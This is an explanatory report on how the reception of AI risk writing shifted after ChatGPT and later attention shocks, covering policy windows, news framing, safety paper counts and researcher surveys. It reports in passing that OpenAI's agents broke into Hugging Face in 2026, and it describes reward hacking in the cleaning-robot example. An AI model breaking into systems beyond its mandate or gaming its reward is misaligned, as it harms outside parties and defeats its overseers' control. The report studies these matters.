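# Timing of AI risk publications relative to ChatGPT and other attention shocks

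## Attention shocks, policy windows and how reception is measured

Researchers, philosophers and campaigners had been publishing analyses of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but most of that work circulated among specialists. Within a year, government ministers were discussing some of the same dangers at an international summit, and by 2026 members of the US Congress were writing bills about them.

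In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, told a public consultation that the European Union's draft AI Act had a gap. The draft regulated particular uses of AI but did not address general-purpose models, which can serve thousands of uses at once. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, an article written from inside the institute, ChatGPT then made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". This account credits the institute with foresight, so the institute has an interest in it.

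However, Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI stayed stable from 2020 to 2024 and that ChatGPT had little effect on them, according to *How the European Parliament Discussed AI* (2026), a notice from the German internet research centre CAIS. Both accounts can be true, since a legislature can add rules for general-purpose models while giving the same reasons for regulating. But a researcher who counted narratives would reach a different conclusion about whether ChatGPT mattered than one who followed a single provision.

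### Shocks and windows

An attention shock is an event that sharply raises news, public or political attention to AI within days or weeks. A policy window is a limited period in which officials are ready to act on a problem and proposals can advance. Counts of newspaper articles and polls are enough to detect a shock, but a policy window also requires someone in authority with a decision to make.

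The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book drew on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that specialists refine, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. A window opens when someone can join the three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that most windows close unused because attention shifts suddenly to another problem, so a solution may have to exist before anyone wants it. Thomas Birkland later gave a more precise definition of Kingdon's "focusing event", an event that draws sudden attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. It covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular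 place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time.

Attention does not reliably lead to action. The standard American case, according to DeLeo and colleagues, is school shootings, which dominate the agenda but seldom change the law, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own versions of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

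Both outcomes occurred in US AI policy during 2026. In the spring, previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described an administration considering whether to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In early June President Trump took a milder step that a president can take alone, signing an order that asked developers to submit models for voluntary review. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still judged that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry.

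September's shock came when the House had little time left to vote. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the heads of several laboratories called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed bills from both parties and noted that the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee had cleared eleven AI bills in July and that none had reached the floor by 17 September. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs had declared that the window was open "for now" (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), but OpenAI wants particular laws, which makes it a poor judge of whether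 the window is open. On Kingdon's criteria, Congress had the problem and the proposals but lacked an opportunity to vote.

The November elections did not settle the matter either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* stresses that the new Democratic majorities still face a presidential veto and the Senate's 60-vote threshold for most legislation.

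A policy window can also open without a shock about danger. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) analysed 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020, when the national agenda on AI was still taking shape. The great majority of the events and statistics in them concerned economic benefit or geopolitical rivalry. Ethics came up often in statements of principle but much less often in concrete proposals. Schiff thought the window was "not yet closed" in the paper, whose last listed revision came a month before ChatGPT's release. Officials were ready to act on AI, but a warning of catastrophe would have reached them while they were focused on economics and geopolitics.

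### The shocks from 2014 to 2026

The table gives the main shocks in order. The right-hand column records who chose the moment, which matters for Birkland's definition.

| Date | Event | Who chose the moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2014 | Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears; Stephen Hawking warns that AI could end the human race | Author and speaker |
| 9–15 March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | DeepMind |
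| 18 March 2018 | An Uber self-driving test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona | Nobody |
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 language model, citing misuse | OpenAI |
| 11 June 2022 | A Google engineer says publicly that the chatbot LaMDA is sentient | The engineer |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause in training the largest models | Future of Life Institute |
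| 30 May 2023 | Scientists and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | UK government |
| 17–22 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days | The board |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall after the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model | Nobody (the fall) |
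| Spring 2026 | Previews of Anthropic's Mythos raise alarm about hacking | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face | Nobody |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher resigns with a warning; heads of laboratories call for a slower pace | The researcher and the executives |
| Autumn 2026 | AI-assisted hackers compromise more than 100 companies' websites within weeks | The hackers |

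The figure in the last row comes from *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). The selection of events is a matter of judgement, since there is no agreed threshold of news coverage that separates a shock from an ordinary busy week. It also leaves out every event that might have caught on but did not, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such events catch on.

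Few of the rows are focusing events in Birkland's sense. His *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he labelled a work in progress, reserves the term for unexpected events that the main players cannot schedule, and distinguishes them from technological changes that look sudden but build up over time. ChatGPT's launch fits badly because OpenAI chose the date and no particular community was harmed. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh's *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (2025) nevertheless treats the launch as a focusing event, using Kingdon's looser framework, in which a symbol that catches on also counts. Kingdon's example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the cost of high-technology medicine. He thought such symbols work because they capture something people already vaguely sense. If ChatGPT was such a symbol, the older literature may have helped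 create the unease that it captured, but this is a guess that dates alone cannot confirm.

Birkland cautions that nobody can tell how focal an event was until its effects appear, and in his own work he looked for them over the two years after the event. By that standard, any verdict on the 2026 rows is provisional.

### Three fates of older work

Reception means the citations, news coverage, peer review, and use by officials or laboratories that a work receives after publication. An attention shock can change the reception of work published years earlier.

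"Rediscovered" describes an older work that people read and cite markedly more after a shock, relative to the growth of its field. The qualification is essential, because when a field expands nearly everything in it collects more citations. A baseline correction divides the work's rise in citations by the growth of the field:

relative rise = (citations per year after ÷ citations per year before) ÷ (papers in the field per year after ÷ papers in the field per year before)

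Suppose a book goes from 20 citations a year to 60 while its field goes from 1,000 papers a year to 4,000. The relative rise is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, so the book's citations tripled but grew more slowly than the field. A value clearly above 1 suggests rediscovery, provided the rise began after the shock. The result also depends on how the field is defined. The same book might gain share among all machine learning papers but lose it among AI safety papers. The fairest comparison is with other works published around the same time, because citations to most papers peak within a few years and then decline.

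An older work is "overtaken" when newer works on the same question displace it. The signs are that its share of citations falls as later works are cited where it once would have been, and that review articles start their account of the question with something more recent. Its total number of citations may still rise.

"Absorbed" describes an older work whose ideas others use without citing it. This is the hardest outcome to establish, because two people can reach the same idea independently. A good case needs something distinctive in the later text, such as an unusual definition or a specific proposal. It also needs a way the idea could have reached that text, such as a consultation response on file, an author who advised the drafters, or a shared member of staff. A general resemblance, such as both texts saying that AI could be dangerous, is not evidence of absorption.

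Different groups of readers can receive the same work differently. For example, journalists may rediscover a book that research in the field has already superseded. Some works go unread both before and after a shock.

### What each measure misses

Citation counts are the easiest measure to obtain, but it is easy to read too much into them because a citation does not prove that anyone read the work. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis collected 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, then kept those whose abstracts said that they applied, tested or examined it. That left 334, just under 10%. Some of the discarded articles surely used the theory without saying so in the abstract, but a bare count would still have overstated serious use several times over. Counts also depend on the database. Google Scholar shows more than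 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book, while this search covered only peer-reviewed articles in English. Such a search would not find the blog and forum posts that made up much of the early writing on AI risk.

News counts measure public attention but provide little information about what the coverage contained. In their study of disease outbreaks, DeLeo and colleagues counted *New York Times* stories that named a disease in the headline or opening paragraphs, and separately counted mentions in the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of what members say on the floor. Separate counts were sensible because the press and Congress can react at different speeds. Neither count shows whether anybody drew on earlier research. Birkland concedes that his first models had a similar gap, since they measured the size of the agenda after an event and ignored the content of the discussion.

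Peer review gives a clear result, acceptance or rejection, but it reflects the judgment of a handful of people on one version of a manuscript at one venue. A rejection may reflect length or fit more than doubts about the argument, and many works were never submitted for review.

Use by officials matters most to policy but leaves the least evidence. A blogger writing as gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that laws passed in a crisis draw almost entirely on proposals that already existed. One example is a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which the post traces to recommendations a commission published nine months before the SolarWinds hack came to light. The post gives no sources for its cases, and in all of them the proposals came through relationships inside government, so they are weak evidence of how an outside researcher's paper fares. But if the argument is even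 partly right, a work can shape a law without being cited in it.

### Why before and after is not enough

A difference in reception before and after ChatGPT can't simply be credited to its release, because much else happened over the same period. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues study how talk of AI risk shifted in EU policy documents and news articles. They focus on two events, the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act. These overlapped, so any shift in vocabulary has at least two possible causes.

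Five rival explanations apply to almost any comparison across these years. The first is that models improved, so a reader in 2023 or 2026 may have taken a warning more seriously because the technology was closer to what the warning described. Lehane gives this reason for OpenAI's support of state bills that it had not endorsed before, citing "the recent jump in capabilities". This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another firm that summer, but it may also be correct.

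New evidence also arrived. In 2016, the argument that an AI system might attack outsiders on its own rested mainly on thought experiments, whereas an author in August 2026 could point to Hugging Face. The field grew, so more people were available to cite any given work. Authors became better known: Dario Amodei was a researcher at Google when he co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, and chief executive of Anthropic when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. Formats also changed, from a long and demanding book like *Superintelligence* to the extinction statement of 2023, a single sentence that a newspaper could print whole.

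The effects of these shocks are also hard to separate. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience with a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. An apparent effect of ChatGPT may therefore be the combined effect of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement. DeLeo and colleagues addressed this problem by modeling COVID-19 as one of several outbreaks over 25 years, which is hardly possible with AI's shorter record. Campaigners also tend to publish when people are already paying attention, so high attention can be a cause of a publication as well as a result.

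### What a matched comparison can remove

A matched comparison looks at two publications that are alike in author, argument or type but differ in date. Features they share cannot explain a difference in their reception. A paper sent to reviewers twice has the same central argument both times, a repeated survey keeps the same wording and format, and two essays by one author share that author's talent and style.

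Each kind of match leaves some differences besides timing. Authors revise a rejected paper before resubmitting it, often on the reviewers' advice. A repeated survey reaches new respondents. A writer's second essay benefits from any reputation the first one earned.

Matching publications cannot remove the effects of what changed in the world between their dates. A later date brings more attention, but also stronger models, more evidence and a larger field, so comparing dates measures the combined effect of all these changes. Separating attention from capability requires a period in which one changed and the other barely did. The weeks after ChatGPT's release come closest. OpenAI had built the chatbot on a model that finished training in early 2022, and developers could already pay for access to closely related models, so public awareness changed far more than the underlying technology. That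 period ended on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4, eight days before the pause letter.

The other limit is chance. A paper that fails one year and succeeds the next may just have drawn more sympathetic reviewers the second time, and a single pair of outcomes isn't enough to rule that out.

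## What changed after ChatGPT: news coverage, public concern and research output

News coverage of AI grew more than sixfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the US, the UK and India, covering six months on either side of the launch. Their abstract reports a tenfold rise, but the paper's monthly averages are 132 articles before the launch and 842 after, a 6.4-fold rise. That figure may still be slightly high, because they found the articles through Google, which seems to favour recent pages. The sample also excludes paywalled newspapers such as the *New York Times*.

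### How the coverage described danger

The team used software to tag every sentence about AI with "frames", standard descriptions of a situation such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards, and the number rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of the increase in number came from the growth in AI coverage as a whole, since the share grew by only a fifth.

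The tone changed more than that figure suggests. Two readers coded 400 sentences containing a danger frame, half from each period, for whether AI was the source of the danger, a remedy for it, or neither. One reader judged AI to be the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Warning frames tripled as a share of all frames.

Much of the new worry concerned particular uses, such as cheating in exams and more convincing email fraud. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled as a share of those the readers coded. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human tasks as well as people can, rose from 15 before the launch to 100 after, but made up about 1.9% of the total in both periods. ChatGPT therefore brought a bigger audience for AI in general, but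 the press did not devote a larger share of its AI coverage to the subject of the older superintelligence literature.

### The launch and the spring of 2023

The "after" period in Ryazanov and colleagues' study ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement. It covers both the weeks when ChatGPT was the main news and the spring, when GPT-4, the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google came in quick succession. The study's averages therefore cannot show which of these events produced the warnings.

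In *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a smaller Swedish study, the number of newspaper opinion pieces on AI began to climb in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 and the pause letter. The study covered 74 pieces that were really about AI, published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three academics sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk (31 pieces), a long-term or existential risk (11) or no risk (32). Pieces on short-term risk increased most steeply, while those on long-term risk rose more modestly.

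Some of those long-term warnings also came before the spring. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* published an article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. But there are only 11 pieces, and one mathematician seems to have written four of them, so a few prolific writers can shape the trend. No politician or campaign group in the sample wrote about long-term risk.

Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, suggest that public concern about extinction from AI kept growing for months after the launch. The group asked Americans to name three events that could wipe out humanity within a century. The share who named AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The group describes this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. It suggests that coverage of ChatGPT caused the rise,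 but by April respondents could also have read about the pause letter. Both surveys took place after the launch, so they provide no pre-launch baseline. The April survey had 350 participants, recruited through an online panel, so 12.3% is about 43 people.

British newspapers were printing warnings of extinction long before ChatGPT. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database in June 2023 for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". She found about 200 in the UK press since 2007 and more than 2,000 in English-language news worldwide since 2005. The worldwide number started to climb around 2017. She says the discussion exploded in 2023 but gives no yearly totals, so her count doesn't show how large the increase was.

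Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, also says that when she began her article she knew "alignment" only as something done to car tyres. AI researchers had for years used the word to mean making a system's goals match what people want. The British press articles she examines from before 2023 quote Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom at length on the danger, so the press had apparently reported the warnings but little of the technical work on preventing harm.

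Google searches for existential risk from AI are consistent with the surveys: they jumped in the spring of 2023 and had dropped back by the end of the year. Most likely, ChatGPT's release drew attention to AI and its everyday misuse, and fear of extinction spread widely only in the spring. The evidence for the timing of that fear is limited to search data and one small survey. Because GPT-4 came out in the same weeks as the warnings, none of this evidence can separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of a better model.

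### Research output

Research output rose later than press coverage. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The first two of these conferences in 2026 accepted 999 safety papers. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% at the first two conferences of 2026. These figures come from a language model's classification of every paper by its title and abstract.

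The delay fits the conference calendar. Authors submitted papers for the 2023 conferences between September 2022 and May 2023, so some had finished their work before ChatGPT launched. The 2024 conferences were the first whose submissions all came after both the launch and the spring 2023 warnings.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports a similar rise across a wider set of conferences. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The sharpest acceleration again came between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because the two counts share three conferences and both rely on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The counts also differ on early topics. Silva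 and Oduro found that more than half the safety papers of 2020 dealt with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, whereas the largest topic in the early years of the three-conference count was robustness to deliberately misleading inputs.

ChatGPT and its rivals gave researchers something new to study, which could explain this growth even if warnings about AI had no effect. Silva and Oduro link the shift in topics to the spread of chat models. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, became one of the largest areas. Four topics close to the older warnings together made up only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025: scheming by AI systems, methods for controlling untrusted ones, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk.

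Many of the authors were also new to the subject. Five of the nine safety papers at the three main conferences in 2019 had a link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Newcomers from general machine learning probably knew less of the older literature, though publication counts don't measure this.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, gets different results using a much broader definition of safety that includes topics such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and growth of 315% over that period, almost all of it before ChatGPT. *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found about 45,000 articles and growth of 312%. ETO noted an especially large jump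 in 2023, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, the same share as in the earlier edition.

The newest figures, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. They include 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%. Research on large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, grew by 886% in the same years, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Among the ten leading countries, only India's safety output grew faster than that, and it must have started from a low base.

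Whether safety research's share grew after ChatGPT depends on how safety is defined. Work on highly capable models made up a rapidly growing share of papers at the leading conferences. But the broad literature on trustworthy AI had already been growing fast for years, and its share did not noticeably increase in 2023.

### Theory: overtaken or outnumbered

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, form beliefs and pursue goals, seems to have declined most. Much early work on AI risk was of this kind because there were no capable systems to experiment on. Silva and Oduro found that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and concluded that the area had almost disappeared.

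The share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but the number of papers changed little, from about 6 of the 34 safety papers in 2020 to about 8 of the 1,282 papers in 2025. Silva and Oduro mark 2020 as unstable because it had fewer than 50 safety papers. One extra paper that year would have moved the share by about three percentage points. The fall is too large to be a sampling accident, but the 2020 share is very rough.

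By these counts, theory papers were outnumbered, but they would count as overtaken only if newer work on the same questions had replaced them. Red-teaming papers don't address the same questions. One may show that a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, but that has no bearing on how an agent should reason about a world that contains copies of itself. Experiments on deception might be a better example, since they test in real models what theorists could once only argue about. However, Silva and Oduro counted only 14 papers on scheming and deception in six years, too few to have displaced much at these conferences.

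Conferences are also a poor place to look for this kind of theory, because much of it appeared in technical reports and on internet forums. Staffing gives some independent evidence of decline. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. It lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the main centre of agent foundations, with ten staff and 2024 as its year of closure. MIRI still exists, but in 2024 it gave up its agent foundations team and turned to warning the public and policymakers. It did so because it had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time, not because anyone had shown that its questions were settled or mistaken.

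### The baseline correction at work

The growth of the field sets a high bar for any older paper. The table shows how much the three main conferences grew after 2022, in safety papers and overall.

| Year | Safety papers | Growth since 2022 | All accepted papers | Growth since 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 48 | – | 4,998 | – |
| 2023 | 101 | 2.1-fold | 6,619 | 1.3-fold |
| 2024 | 370 | 7.7-fold | 8,905 | 1.8-fold |
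| 2025 | 744 | 15.5-fold | 12,249 | 2.5-fold |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on AI accidents by Dario Amodei and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI and universities, is a natural test case. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five research problems. The robot should avoid negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room. It should avoid reward hacking, such as covering up a mess so that it no longer sees one to clean. Scalable oversight requires it to learn well even when people can check only a little of its work. Safe exploration requires it to avoid trying dangerous actions, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Finally, it should cope with distributional shift, such as moving from an office to a factory floor that looks nothing like the place where it was trained.

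Suppose that the paper received 100 citations in 2022 and 500 in 2024. These two numbers are hypothetical, but the growth of the field is not. The correction gives

relative rise = (500 ÷ 100) ÷ (370 ÷ 48) = 5 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 0.65

The paper's citations rose fivefold, but its share among safety papers fell by about a third. Relative to all papers at the same conferences, its citations rose about 2.8-fold (5 ÷ 1.8), which would count as rediscovery. Both results could be right because they compare the paper with different fields.

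The result also depends on which years are compared. If the paper had gone from 100 citations in 2022 to 200 in 2023, it would nearly have kept pace with the safety literature. To keep pace through 2025, it would have needed about 1,550 citations that year. An older work could keep pace during the year of greatest public excitement and fall behind afterwards, when researchers who had entered the field in 2023 began to publish.

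However, a ratio of 0.65 would not prove that the paper had been overtaken. A work that has lost only a third of its share after eight years may be doing better than others of its age. "Concrete Problems" also introduced the phrase "scalable oversight", which researchers may now use as the name of a research area without citing the paper. Silva and Oduro counted 113 papers on that topic between 2020 and 2025. Measuring how often this happened would require checking how many of them cite the original.

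### Did extinction risk crowd out present harms?

As warnings of extinction spread in 2023, critics complained that the warnings were drawing attention and money away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that talk of hypothetical catastrophe diverts resources and legislators' attention. This argument depends on news space and legislative time being limited.

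The complaint slightly predates the pause letter. On 24 February 2023, six days after its piece about Russian roulette, *Göteborgs-Posten* ran an article whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". One of the article's writers later worked on the Swedish study of opinion pieces, and Bruinsma and colleagues had someone else code it.

News about present harms grew as extinction entered the debate, which is evidence against strong crowding out. In Sweden, articles on short-term risk increased more than those on long-term risk. On the large news sites, fraud and other specific abuses accounted for much of the growth in coverage of dangers. A weaker effect is still possible, because short-term risks might have received even more coverage had nobody mentioned extinction.

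Search data allow a slightly more direct test. A statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics, after controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but interest in existential risk seemed to reduce interest in copyright and increase interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates are only suggestive, because the model assumes that no other hidden cause links the topics, which is unlikely.

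Funders do not seem to have lost interest in AI's present harms either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on these harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities set before the spring.

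The best evidence comes from three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025). People read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. Because the headlines were assigned at random, these results can be read as effects of the headlines. But the experiments measured what individuals worry about, so they don't test Buolamwini's objection, which was about money and legislators' time.

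Silva and Oduro raise a different version of the objection that these results do not address. Ethics papers at the ten conferences increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so research on present harms did not shrink. In 2025, however, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Silva and Oduro argue that safety has become the main framework for judging AI and that its definition excludes racial harm. Of 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race in their abstracts and none named Black communities.

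This is partly because Silva and Oduro usually put papers on social bias in language models in the ethics category. To account for this, they also recorded each abstract's vocabulary, whatever its category. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race used the language of safety to describe racial harm. If companies and governments regulate mainly what they call safety, research on present harms could lose influence even as it keeps growing.

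## One survey of AI researchers, published four times

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research project AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine learning researchers what they expected from advanced AI, including how likely it was to end in catastrophe. Katja Grace led all four rounds and kept the questions almost identical. Two sets of results came out before ChatGPT and two after, so the series shows how the press and campaigners received similar findings at different times.

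In the oldest question about catastrophe, respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 Grace added two more direct questions and gave each to a different random group. For the general question, one group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". For the control question, another group estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.

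The table sets out the four rounds, with respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Fieldwork | Published | Respondents | Main result on extremely bad outcomes | Reception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | May 2017 | 352 | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome | Among the most discussed papers of 2017, according to AI Impacts |
| June–August 2022 | August 2022 | 738 | Median 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome; 5% on the general question, 10% on the control question | Campaigners quoted it widely in spring 2023 |
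| October 2023 | January 2024 | 2,778 | The same three medians as in 2022 | Headlines within days; criticism of the wording and sample |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | Median 10% on the general question | Journalists cited it in the debate over slowing AI down |

### Researchers' answers before and after ChatGPT

By October 2023 respondents had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, yet their estimates of extinction risk were almost the same as in the summer of 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean answer rose from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and fell from 20.5% to 19.4% on the control question. On the oldest question, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

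Researchers did come to expect faster progress. In the 2022 round, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the next round, that date moved up to 2047, after moving by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

AI researchers' support for safety research grew mostly before ChatGPT. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in the summer of 2022, then barely moved, reaching 70% in 2023 and 72% in December 2024. Some of the change may reflect new people entering the field rather than individuals changing their views.

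The median on the general question doubled to 10% in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. But the mean rose only to 18.3%. Grace had already noted in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the middle respondent was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Since people tend to give round numbers, a small change in opinion could have doubled the median.

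### From a web page to the *New York Times*

AI Impacts published *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* as a web page of results on 3 August 2022, the day the survey closed. The team had contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 17% responded. A quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

In a blog post the next day, Grace explained that she had added the extinction questions because, in retrospect, respondents could have used "extremely bad" to mean something disastrous but much milder than extinction. She found it most interesting that both new medians were "very high", since this suggested that respondents had not been exaggerating.

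Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that every round had received substantial attention. She gave no figures for August 2022 and conceded that the announcement had been "terse".

The round became famous for the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin's fact-check for the technology site Warp News, dated the claim's spread to the end of 2022, around ChatGPT's release or soon after. The claim gained momentum when Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, made it the main argument of a popular talk. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* repeated Harris's version to an audience very different from the usual readers of AI forecasts.

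On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release and two days after the pause letter, the *New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They then wrote that a 2022 survey had asked over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" about future risk, and that half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Fortune (2023) reported on the essay the same day. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar claim in *Time*.

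This looks like rediscovery, except that seven months is a short time for a survey to be forgotten. The findings were the same as in August, but their audience had grown enormously. There was also some absorption, since neither Tegmark's sentence nor the essay's account of the survey named AI Impacts.

### How many researchers were "half"?

The figure of one half comes from the control question. Sundin found that 162 people answered it and 81 of them, exactly half, gave 10% or more. "Over 700" was the number who took any part in the survey. The essay also left out the condition about losing control, so its description better fits the general question, which 149 people answered. Their median answer was 5%, so at most 74 of them gave more than 5%.

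Harari and his co-authors could have made nearly the same point accurately. Of the 559 people who answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 48% gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. However, the team sampled authors at two conferences, many of them academics, and did not select people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies".

Sundin's own main objection is weaker. He divided 162 by the 4,271 people contacted and said the resulting 4% response rate was too low to support far-reaching conclusions. This treats people who never saw the control question as if they had declined to answer it. AI Impacts replied that it shows most questions to only a random share of respondents so that it can ask more questions without making the survey too long. Asking a random subset makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error is about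 eight percentage points either way, before allowing for who chose to take part. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question and 51.4% gave a probability of at least 10%, so the finding held up with four times as many respondents.

AI Impacts' reply is less convincing about people who dropped out of the 2022 round, the one that became famous. Most of its evidence comes from 2023, when 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. That year, 2,704 of 2,778 respondents answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, compared with only 559 of 738 in 2022. AI Impacts described some of the 2022 responses as partial, so drop-out may have been a bigger problem in that round.

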